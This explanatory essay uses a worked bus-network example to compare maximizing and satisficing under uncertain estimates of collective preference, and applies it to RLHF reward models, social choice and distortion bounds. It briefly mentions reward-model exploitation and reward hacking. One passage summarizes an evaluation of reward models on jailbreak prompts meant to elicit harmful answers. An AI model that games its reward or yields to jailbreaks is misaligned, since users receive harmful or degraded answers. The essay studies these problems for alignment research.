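# Satisficing versus maximizing when acting on uncertain estimates of collective preference

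## The problem of choosing for many people whose preferences are only partly known

A collective preference is a ranking or score of options that combines many people's preferences by a stated rule. Town councils, health services and companies that build AI systems have to act on collective preferences but rarely know them. Instead, they estimate them from surveys or ratings, with a margin of error. They can then *maximize*, by choosing the option with the highest estimated score, or *satisfice*, which roughly means choosing an option that is good enough across most or all of the preferences people might turn out to have.

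The two policies often pick the same option, but they can differ when the estimate is unreliable and the top-scoring option would be very bad for some of the people affected. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use real people's preferences about who should receive a donated kidney and where a charity should send food. Mistakes about what people want do serious harm in these settings, and the people harmed can't opt out. Once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, they argue, getting it to follow human preferences becomes a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's votes, preferences or welfare into one decision. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks the political version of the question, which is whether anyone can choose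 values for an AI system without simply imposing their own on people with different values.

### Utility, and how to add it up

Decision theorists use a number called utility to measure how much a person prefers an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, they use expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The right choice therefore depends on how much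 the walker prefers one outcome to another, as well as on the order of the outcomes.

Differences in utility are harder to interpret between people than within one person. If utility measures one person's preferences, those preferences don't determine how her 10 compares with her neighbor's 10, so averaging their utilities assumes a common scale. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to rate chatbots' answers on a slider, which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The slider captures how strongly someone likes an answer, which a choice between two answers does not. The researchers acknowledge, however, that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

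Aggregating preferences means applying a rule that turns everyone's preferences into a single ranking, score or winner. There are many such rules, and they can give different results for the same preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three rules each produce a different winner from the same ballots. One rule awards points by rank, another repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and the third compares the options in pairs and discards the narrowest majority when the majorities run in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

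More rules become available when utilities can be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two famous ones. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility, and maximin judges an option by how well off it leaves the worst-off person. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted sums with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the collective preference obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights give the plain average, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe as a standard goal.

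### Two options and an unknown minority

Suppose a town council must choose between two bus networks and can measure each person's utility from them on a common scale from 0 to 100. Network A concentrates buses on the main roads. It gives each member of the majority a utility of 90 and each member of a minority who depend on the side streets a utility of 10. Network B spreads the buses out, giving each majority member 70 and each minority member 60. The council does not know the minority's share of the population, s. It estimates s at 0.25, assigning a probability of 1/2 to that value and 1/4 each to 0.10 and 0.40.

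| Option | Each majority member | Each minority member | Average if s = 0.10 (probability 1/4) | Average if s = 0.25 (probability 1/2) | Average if s = 0.40 (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 82 | 70 | 58 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 69 | 67.5 | 66 |

Average utility is 90 − 80s under A and 70 − 10s under B. The two averages are equal when s is 2/7, or about 0.29, which is a little above the council's estimate. Across the three possibilities, A's average varies by 24 points and B's by 3.

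Whether the council's uncertainty about s matters depends on the rule it uses to choose. A would win a majority vote at all three values of s, since the minority is always less than half the town. B would win under maximin at all three, because the worst-off residents get 60 from B and only 10 from A. The choice depends on s only if the council compares averages, which is the rule used from here on. The example is simpler than real cases because the council knows exactly what each network is worth to each kind of resident and is unsure only how many of each kind there are.

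### From a sample to an estimate

A council would normally estimate s by surveying some residents, and the likely error depends on how many it asks. The three possible values in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is roughly the standard error from a random sample of 17 residents. A random sample of 1,000 would reduce the error to about 0.014, small enough that the council could be confident that s lies below the crossing point.

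A survey that is large in total can be small on any one question. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible chatbot answers to sensitive prompts, and each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned that study into a public dataset of what the participants wanted an answer to do or avoid. It covers 986 prompts, with criteria from an average of 16.7 participants per prompt.

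Real samples aren't random draws either. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and Hitzig and colleagues write that their data cannot support strong claims about how people in general would respond. Kirk and colleagues put much more effort into recruitment, with samples matched to the census in the UK and the US and separate quotas for countries elsewhere, but their pool still skews White, Western and educated. A bigger sample drawn the same way would have the same skew and a smaller reported margin of error.

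Choosing the right people to ask is an old problem outside AI. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, whose organizers draw members by lot so that the group resembles the population. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) treats the number of randomly chosen voters needed to represent a population as the central question in designing such assemblies. AI adds many more options, because a chatbot can produce endless different answers to endless different prompts, while a ballot lists only a few candidates. Halpern and colleagues point out that an estimate of what people want from a chatbot therefore has to generalize from the answers people judged to answers nobody has seen, from the test prompts to new prompts, and from the people asked to everyone else.

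### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Probabilities enter this problem in three places, and the mathematics looks much the same in each.

One distribution is over people. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes a population's preferences as a probability distribution over rankings, where the probability of a ranking is the proportion of people who hold it. The spread of this distribution is *disagreement*, and it can be known exactly. If the council learned that s is exactly 0.25, a quarter of the town would still get 10 under network A, and no further survey would change that. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets of human ratings of AI answers and finds that the disagreement is often clustered or polarized, which is closer to the two blocs in the bus example than to a bell curve.

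Another distribution is over hypotheses about the collective preference, with the council assigning probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the three values of s. The spread of this distribution is *estimation uncertainty*. It describes the council's knowledge rather than the town, and more data can shrink it. A chooser who ignores this uncertainty and keeps only the best guess, s = 0.25, is using a *point estimate*.

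Two towns show why the difference matters. In the first, the council knows that network A is worth 10 to a quarter of residents and 90 to the rest. In the second, all residents have the same preferences, but the council doesn't know what they are. There is a 3/4 chance that A is worth 90 to everyone and a 1/4 chance that it is worth 10. The expected average for A is 70 in both towns. Asking one resident would settle the matter in the second town, but in the first the council has nothing left to learn and only has to decide who should lose out.

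Machine learning researchers call uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty inherent in the data *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators (the people who label or rate the data) as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. The two kinds can be measured separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains several networks to estimate the value of the same action and uses the variance among their estimates to measure epistemic uncertainty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by the variance among several human ratings of the action. The dice metaphor can mislead, because if a council keeps choosing options like A, the bad outcomes may fall on the same residents every time instead of evening out as bad luck does over many throws.

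Telling indifference apart from strong disagreement also requires the right kind of data. Suppose researchers ask each person to choose once between two options, and the result is an even split. Perhaps nobody cares much either way, or the population is split into two camps with strong, opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, however many people take part, but two can under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.

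The remaining distribution is over actions, and the chooser creates it. For example, the council could toss a coin to choose between A and B. A language model similarly assigns a probability to every possible answer and then draws one. These probabilities describe how the chooser acts, not what people want or what the chooser doesn't know. Such randomness is central to the *quantilizer*, a rule that picks at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions.

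### The same problem in training a chatbot

These problems arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the leading method for fitting language models to human preferences. Developers start with a model trained to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Next they show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from data that Kirk and colleagues collected, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes.

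The developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual training method assumes that the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as well as possible. The score is a *proxy* for the value that people really want, and it is a point estimate, a single number for each answer with no margin of error.

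As Conitzer and colleagues note, RLHF methods assume that a single true reward lies behind everyone's choices, and that the choices reflect it apart from some noise. That is about right for the question about the South African president. For a question about abortion or immigration, this assumption treats disagreement as error, which is the same confusion that separated the two towns. The fitted score still has a precise interpretation when people disagree.

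Then the developers optimize. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, and left to itself this process would chase the score wherever it led. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model can then drift a long way from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without giving better answers. So developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from a *reference model*, typically the language model as it stood before this stage. The training target becomes

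average reward − τ × (distance from the reference model),

where τ is a number that the developers choose. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name *KL penalty*. It takes the answers that the tuned model gives, looks at how many times likelier each has become than it was under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. A model that has not changed has a distance of zero.

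Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the unusual answer one point higher. With no penalty, the best policy would always give the unusual answer. With τ = 1, the best policy gives it 23% of the time, and with τ = 0.2, 94% of the time, even though the reward model hasn't changed. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model can become much larger after optimization.

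RLHF as developers practice it therefore maximizes the reward model's score, subject to a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the reference model. In its standard form, the penalty does not account for how uncertain the score is for a particular answer, or for whether the people who disliked that answer were scattered at random or all belonged to the same group.

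## What a single estimate of collective preference measures and what it hides

The case for maximizing depends on three assumptions: the chooser has correct probabilities for what people might want, everyone's utility is on a common scale, and the chooser cares only about the population's average utility, not about how utility varies between people or how uncertain the average is. Someone who accepts all three should choose the option with the highest expected average utility, because any other option gives up some of it for something the chooser is assumed not to value.

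### When a whole distribution gives the same answer as a best guess

Accounting for uncertainty about the size of the minority does not reduce network A's lead over network B. Weighting A's average utility at each possible minority size by the probability of that size gives 82 × 1/4 + 70 × 1/2 + 58 × 1/4 = 70. The same calculation for B gives 69 × 1/4 + 67.5 × 1/2 + 66 × 1/4 = 67.5. The point estimate, s = 0.25, gives the same figures, so A leads by 2.5 points either way.

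The figures match because average utility under A, 90 − 80s, is linear in s, so its expected value depends only on the mean of s and not on the spread: E[90 − 80s] = 90 − 80 × E[s]. The council would still choose A if it were far more uncertain about s, or not uncertain at all, as long as the mean stayed at 0.25.

The same thing happens in AI systems whose reward is a weighted sum of features. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote a reward function for grass and dirt paths without thinking about lava. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and infers a probability distribution over the true reward's weights for each kind of terrain. If the robot then maximized expected reward, it would behave as if it were certain of the average weights. The paper therefore combines the distribution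 with risk-averse planning, which steers the robot away from terrain whose value is very uncertain.

The shortcut works only if the point estimate is the mean. If the council thought that s was 0.25 with probability 0.6 and 0.40 with probability 0.4, it would choose A using the most likely value, 0.25, but B using the mean, 0.31. A maximizer can also use the distribution to decide whether to collect more data. If the council could learn s before choosing, it would pick A at 0.10 and 0.25 and B at 0.40, for an expected average of 72. Learning s would therefore raise the expected average by 2 points, a gain that a council would miss if it looked only at its point estimate.

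If the council has to choose now, the distribution matters only if the decision rule changes too. One possible change is a penalty for variance. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) considers a chooser whose beliefs about each option follow a bell curve and whose own utility function flattens as outcomes improve, the usual definition of risk aversion. Such a chooser has to mark down options with uncertain values. In a standard case it maximizes

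mean − λ × variance / 2,

where λ measures its aversion to risk. In the bus example, the variance of average utility is 72 for A and about 1.1 for B, so under this formula B wins once λ exceeds about 0.07.

### Whether only the average should matter

It is unclear whether a council should be risk-averse on other people's behalf. Suppose the benefits of A depended on next year's roadworks, and every resident had a 3/4 chance of getting a utility of 90 from it and a 1/4 chance of getting 10. Residents' utilities already reflect their attitudes to risk, so everyone would prefer A, with an expected utility of 70, to a certain 67.5 from B. A council that penalized variance could choose B even though every resident preferred A.

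Harsanyi's theorem excludes such a rule, because it requires the council to be indifferent whenever every resident is. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors have supplied sound ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the theorem is also robust, in that a collective preference that nearly meets its conditions is nearly a weighted sum.

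But this argument concerns risks the residents themselves face. In the original example, residents already know whether they depend on the side streets, and only the council is uncertain. Nobody has agreed to a gamble on s, so a cautious council would not overrule a unanimous preference.

Harsanyi had another argument that does cover this case. He asked what people would choose for their society if they did not know which member they would be. He thought that with an equal chance of being anyone, they would want the highest expected average, which again means A. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in 1971 and concluded that people would protect the worst-off position, which means B. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Rawls's rule guards against extreme deprivation but ignores how welfare is distributed above the minimum. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree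 about ethics, and a larger survey of the town's preferences about buses would not resolve that disagreement.

### Stretching one person's scale

The requirement of a common scale matters just as much in practice. Multiplying every side-street resident's utilities by 1.3, while leaving everyone else's alone, changes nobody's ranking of the networks or willingness to take risks. But at s = 0.25, the averages become 70.75 for A and 72 for B, so the choice switches from A to B. Any increase of more than 20% has the same effect.

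Stretching a group's scale has the same effect as giving its members more weight. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that the weights in Harsanyi's formula represent comparisons between people.

According to Caradonna and Raines (2026) in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, a planner can justify treating different people's utilities as comparable only if there is a common unit, something like an extra dollar, that adds the same amount to everyone's utility whatever else they have. Some populations have no such unit, and others have several. When there are several, the choice between them generally changes which option has the highest total utility.

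Three well-known ways of combining preferences differ only in the unit they use for each person's utility. One adds up expected utilities as they stand, another first rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and the third adds up the logarithms of the utilities. At s = 0.25, the plain sum chooses A, and so does the rescaled sum, which with only two options is just a majority vote. The sum of logarithms chooses B, because a fall from 60 to 10 is much larger on a logarithmic scale than a fall from 90 to 70. Even if the council knew s exactly and knew everything about each resident's preferences, the winner would still depend on the unit.

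### What pairwise choices measure

A reward model fitted to choices between pairs of answers may not estimate average utility. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied choices that depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that standard training then ranks options by *Borda count*, the voting rule that awards points by rank. In this setting, an option's Borda count is its average chance of beating an option drawn at random from the list, counting half a win if the option drawn is itself.

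The result follows from how training fits the scores. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score, whether people preferred it by a little or a lot.

Their proof that this can depart from average utility uses three options, here called X, Y and Z:

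| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

X has more than twice the average utility of Y and would beat both Y and Z in majority votes. But Y gets the highest learned score because 90% of people prefer it to Z, though only by one point. The bus example has only two options, so Borda count gives the same result as majority vote. A reward model trained on residents' choices would favor A even at s = 0.40, where B's average is 8 points higher.

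An option's Borda count also depends on which other options are ranked. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank colors. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue, so blue wins if those are the only options. Then green is added, which the three blue supporters rank last and the two red supporters rank between red and blue. Red now has a Borda count of 7, blue 6 and green 2, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Similarly, when annotators rank a chatbot's answers, the choice of which answers to show them can affect which one ranks highest.

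Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking agrees with average utility if people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. That assumption is reasonable when the variation comes from random slips of attention, but it fails when an option matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

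A better algorithm can't always recover a population's average preference from people's choices. Suppose half of a population values an option 3 points above the alternative and the other half values it 1 point below, so the option is 1 point better on average. In another population, half value it 1 point above and half 3 points below, so it is 1 point worse on average. If people always choose what they prefer, both populations split evenly between the two options.

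### Keeping the whole distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' partial remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns the probabilities of ten possible scores. Training adjusts the distributions so that a random draw for one answer beats a random draw for another about as often as people preferred the first answer to the second. The spread of a distribution represents disagreement and other hidden context, not uncertainty about the estimate.

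The researchers tested the idea on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used a language model, GPT-3.5, to relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so that a reward model could not work out the standard from the prompt. Then they took 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one, and the researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher.

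| Reward model | How it ranks answers | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the distribution helped only when the researchers ranked answers by their 1st percentile, a score that the answer has a 99% chance of exceeding. When they ranked answers by mean score, both versions did worse than the standard model. Harmful answers to jailbreaks tended to have high means and wide spreads because they did well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Ranking by the low percentile penalized the wide spread.

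The evidence is narrow because the disagreement came from two labeling standards rather than two groups of people, and the researchers scored existing answers without training a chatbot on the new scores. Using the 1st percentile also gives small groups a lot of power. If the council applied it to the town's residents, it would compare 10 for A with 60 for B whenever the minority made up more than 1% of the population, and would choose B even if it knew s exactly. If the council instead used a low percentile across its three hypotheses, it would compare averages of 58 for A and 66 for B. It would still choose B, but would go back to A if a survey confirmed that s was 0.25.

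### How much average utility a method can lose

Examples like X, Y and Z show that learning from choices can go wrong without showing how badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that the person chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where a higher β means that choices follow utilities more closely. The *distortion* of a method is then

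the maximum, over all possible populations, of (highest achievable average utility) / (average utility the method delivers),

as the number of people surveyed grows without limit. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. A distortion of 2 means that in some population the method delivers half the average utility it could have.

They compare RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't use a reward score. Nash learning looks for a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every other permitted policy. With no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, this is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the color example, it would always pick blue.

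When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

and Nash learning achieves exactly this. Without a limit on distance from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the same expression. For large β it is at least about β, twice the figure for Nash learning.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 0.1 more | Best possible distortion (Nash learning) | Upper bound for RLHF |
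|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable because the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities flattens out at large differences. Take β = 5 and suppose that about 2.5% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group chooses the special option over any other 99% of the time, and the rest choose against it 51% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of options splits evenly. The special option has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data don't distinguish it from them, so with a long list of options a method would find it only by luck.

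The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently. Perfectly consistent choices reveal the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, which extends the guarantee to separate groups of users. Some randomness helps because people waver more often between options they value about equally.

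RLHF can do worse than Nash learning because it never compares its winner directly with the best option, the policy with the highest average utility. It ranks both by how they do against whatever else is in the data, and the flattening of the curve can distort each of those results. Nash learning has to match the best policy directly, as one of its rivals, so the flattening hurts it only once.

A limit on distance from the reference model can make RLHF's distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with a popular answer that dominates the comparison data but that the reference model almost never gives. The limit stops RLHF from moving to that answer, leaving two others whose scores depend almost entirely on how they did against the popular one. One of them scores slightly higher because a tiny minority loves it, although its average utility is far lower. In such cases the distortion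 grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its original guarantee.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference model gives, rather than from a basic defect of RLHF. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Developers can therefore reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare answers drawn from the reference model.

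All these bounds concern the average, so even a method with a distortion of 1 would choose A for the bus town at s = 0.25 and leave a quarter of the residents with 10.

### If there is no complete ranking to estimate

The methods so far assume that a population has a complete collective ranking. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) doubt that such a ranking exists. People may agree that one option is better than two others without agreeing on how those two compare. Korinek and Balwit would have AI systems follow only a *partial ordering*, made up of the comparisons on which society generally agrees. They count a system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ordering. Requiring near-universal rather than universal agreement settles more questions, such as whether it is good to save lives, but larger groups tend to agree on less. In the bus town, everyone would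 reject a network that was worse than B for every resident. But because a quarter of residents disagree with the rest about A and B, the partial ordering would not rank those two.

Estimation uncertainty can leave similar gaps. A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference, ranking one option above another only if every function agrees. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies how to combine such preferences across people. If a council treated its three values of s the same way, A would be ahead at 0.10 and 0.25 but behind at 0.40, so the council would rank neither network above the other.

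A maximizer can reply that if the council declines to rank A and B, the town still ends up with one of them or with its existing bus timetable, and that whatever breaks the tie then takes the place of a collective preference without anyone having defended it. Korinek and Balwit accept that many such conflicts need an answer. They suggest that society is content to let an AI system's operator decide in some areas, and that governance has to establish a norm in others. Such a norm may make the decision more legitimate, but the people who set it will have the same incomplete information about what everyone wants.

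### If aggregate preference is the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using collective preference as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that those preferences shift with time and context. People also adapt to what is available to them, so someone in oppressive circumstances may come to want very little. The sum of people's stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to their welfare or to what is morally acceptable. Acting on that sum also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point about annotators, who can shift a Borda count by misreporting theirs.

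Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the system's stakeholders negotiate those standards. They think RLHF already works partly this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than say what they want for themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. Choosing a bus network is arguably similar. For a general-purpose assistant, people will also disagree about the standards, such as how much risk of harm is acceptable for a more useful answer. Somebody will then have to estimate from a limited sample which standards the rest of the population could accept, and decide how much agreement is enough.

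## What satisficing means when the estimate is uncertain

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisfice" in the 1950s from "satisfy" and "suffice", and researchers have since used it for several different rules. In a 2022 survey, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs describe two largely unconnected literatures on satisficing. Some of the rules don't involve uncertainty, and those that do can lead to different choices of which bus network to build.

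Most versions of satisficing use a *threshold* (also called an aspiration level or target), which is the level of value that counts as good enough. In the formulas below, t is the threshold and V(x, s) is the average utility of network x if the minority's share is s. So V(A, s) = 90 − 80s and V(B, s) = 70 − 10s.

### Stopping a search, and settling for less than the best

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that people rarely have the information or computing power that maximizing requires. One of his simplifications was to give each outcome a value of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. A homeowner might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. It may seem irrational to treat $16,000 and $25,000 alike, but a seller often receives offers one at a time and has to answer each before the next arrives. The rule is then to look at the options in order and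 take the first x for which

V(x) ≥ t.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried a version of it on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves. By looking for a clearly good line instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

If the council applied this rule to its point estimate with a threshold of 60, it would build whichever network its planners presented first, since A scores 70 and B scores 67.5. That makes sense if drawing up another plan is expensive, but it doesn't help a council that already has both plans and is unsure about s.

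In 1984, the philosopher Michael Slote held that it can be permissible, rationally or morally, to choose a good-enough outcome even when the chooser knows of a better one that is no harder to obtain. For example, someone may sell a house for a large sum while knowing that another buyer would pay more for no extra trouble. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) distinguishes this claim from Simon's. On Slote's view, any x with V(x) ≥ t is permissible, so a council that knew for certain that s was 0.25 could still build B, though it could equally build A. His claim is about how much rationality or morality demands, and it gives the council no reason to think that B is safer.

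### Reaching the threshold despite uncertainty

One of Simon's rules for uncertain outcomes accepts an option only if every outcome it might lead to is satisfactory. With a threshold of 60, B qualifies because its average is at least 66 at all three values of s, but A doesn't because its average could be 58. In many problems, no option would pass.

*Chance satisficing* allows some risk of failure. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, study a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing their average payouts. They distinguish satisfaction, which means picking a machine whose average payout reaches the threshold, from sufficiency, which means being confident enough that it does. Together these give the condition

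P(V(x, s) ≥ t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk of failure that the chooser will accept. A gambler who insists on certainty has to keep testing machines indefinitely, while one who accepts some risk can stop after a finite number of tries. A chooser who doesn't want to fix δ can simply pick the option that is most likely to reach the threshold.

At a threshold of 60, A passes if s is 0.10 or 0.25 and fails if s is 0.40, so its probability of passing is 3/4. B is certain to pass, so the council would choose B, giving up 2.5 points of expected average utility.

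This may not be a good trade. A would miss the threshold by only 2 points, but the rule treats that the same as missing it by 50. To avoid this small shortfall, the council gives up 13 points if s turns out to be 0.10. *Goal-Driven Optimization* (Chen and Sim, 2009) addresses the problem with a criterion that depends on both the size of the shortfall and the probability of success.

If s were 0.25, the proportion of residents who would get at least 60 from A would also be 3/4, but this is a coincidence. That proportion measures disagreement among residents, not uncertainty in the estimate.

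*Robust satisficing* is meant for choosers who can't put probabilities on what they don't know. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose that the chooser first decide what counts as good enough, then pick the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. Simon was concerned with people's limited ability to process information, whereas Schwartz and his colleagues are concerned with information that nobody has. Their main example is a student choosing a college, who has to guess how good each college's departments are, how her interests will change and whether she will get along with her roommate. They think that attaching probabilities to such things can be self-deception, but that she can still ask how wrong her estimates could be before a college stopped being acceptable.

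The answer is the option's *robustness*. For a council whose estimate of s is 0.25, it is

the largest h such that V(x, s) ≥ t whenever s is within h of 0.25.

At a threshold of 60, A passes as long as 90 − 80s ≥ 60, so s can be as high as 0.375 and A tolerates an error of 0.125. B tolerates any error, since its average would be 60 even if every resident depended on the side streets. The council would again choose B.

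Raising the threshold t reduces the error that each network can tolerate. A's tolerance is (70 − t)/80 and B's is (67.5 − t)/10, each capped at the largest possible error. The two are equal when t is about 67.1, and A is more robust above that point.

| Threshold | Probability that A passes | Probability that B passes | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 1 | 1 | 0.1625 | Any |
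| 60 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.125 | Any |
| 67 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |
| 68 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.025 | Fails at the estimate |
| 75 | 1/4 | 0 | Fails at the estimate | Fails at the estimate |

With a threshold of 57, both networks pass at all three values of s, so chance satisficing doesn't decide between them. Robust satisficing still favors B, because A would fail if s were above about 0.41, slightly higher than any value the council considered. At 68, A wins under both rules. At 75, robust satisficing gives no answer, while chance satisficing favors A because B has no chance of reaching the threshold. Chance satisficing favors predictable options when the threshold is low, but can favor a gamble when it is high.

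Operations researchers have developed a version of robust satisficing that computers can apply to large problems. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from a probability distribution estimated from data, and look for the option that best holds up when the true distribution is different. In the form used by Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, the *fragility* of an option is the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

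expected value under P ≥ t − k × (distance from P to the estimated distribution)

for every possible distribution P. The chooser picks the option with the lowest fragility.

In the bus example, P can be the distribution of residents between the two groups, and the distance can be the error in s. At a threshold of 60, the worst case for A is a town where everyone depends on the side streets. The error in s is then 0.75 and A's average is 10, which is 50 points below the threshold, so A's fragility is 50/0.75, or about 67. B's fragility is 0.

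The two kinds of robust satisficing can lead to different choices. At a threshold of 67.3, A tolerates an error of about 0.034 and B only 0.02, so A is better under Schwartz and colleagues' rule. But A's fragility is about 76 and B's about 10, so B is better under the operations researchers' rule. Robustness depends only on how large the error must be before an option misses the threshold, while fragility also depends on how far the option falls short at larger errors.

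*Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) gives a statistical guarantee for the fragility k when the estimate is based on independent random samples. The probability of missing the target by more than k × r is at most the probability that the true distribution is farther than r from the estimate. The latter probability falls exponentially as r grows, provided that extreme values are rare enough. The guarantee would not cover a council whose survey missed certain kinds of residents, because its sample would not be random.

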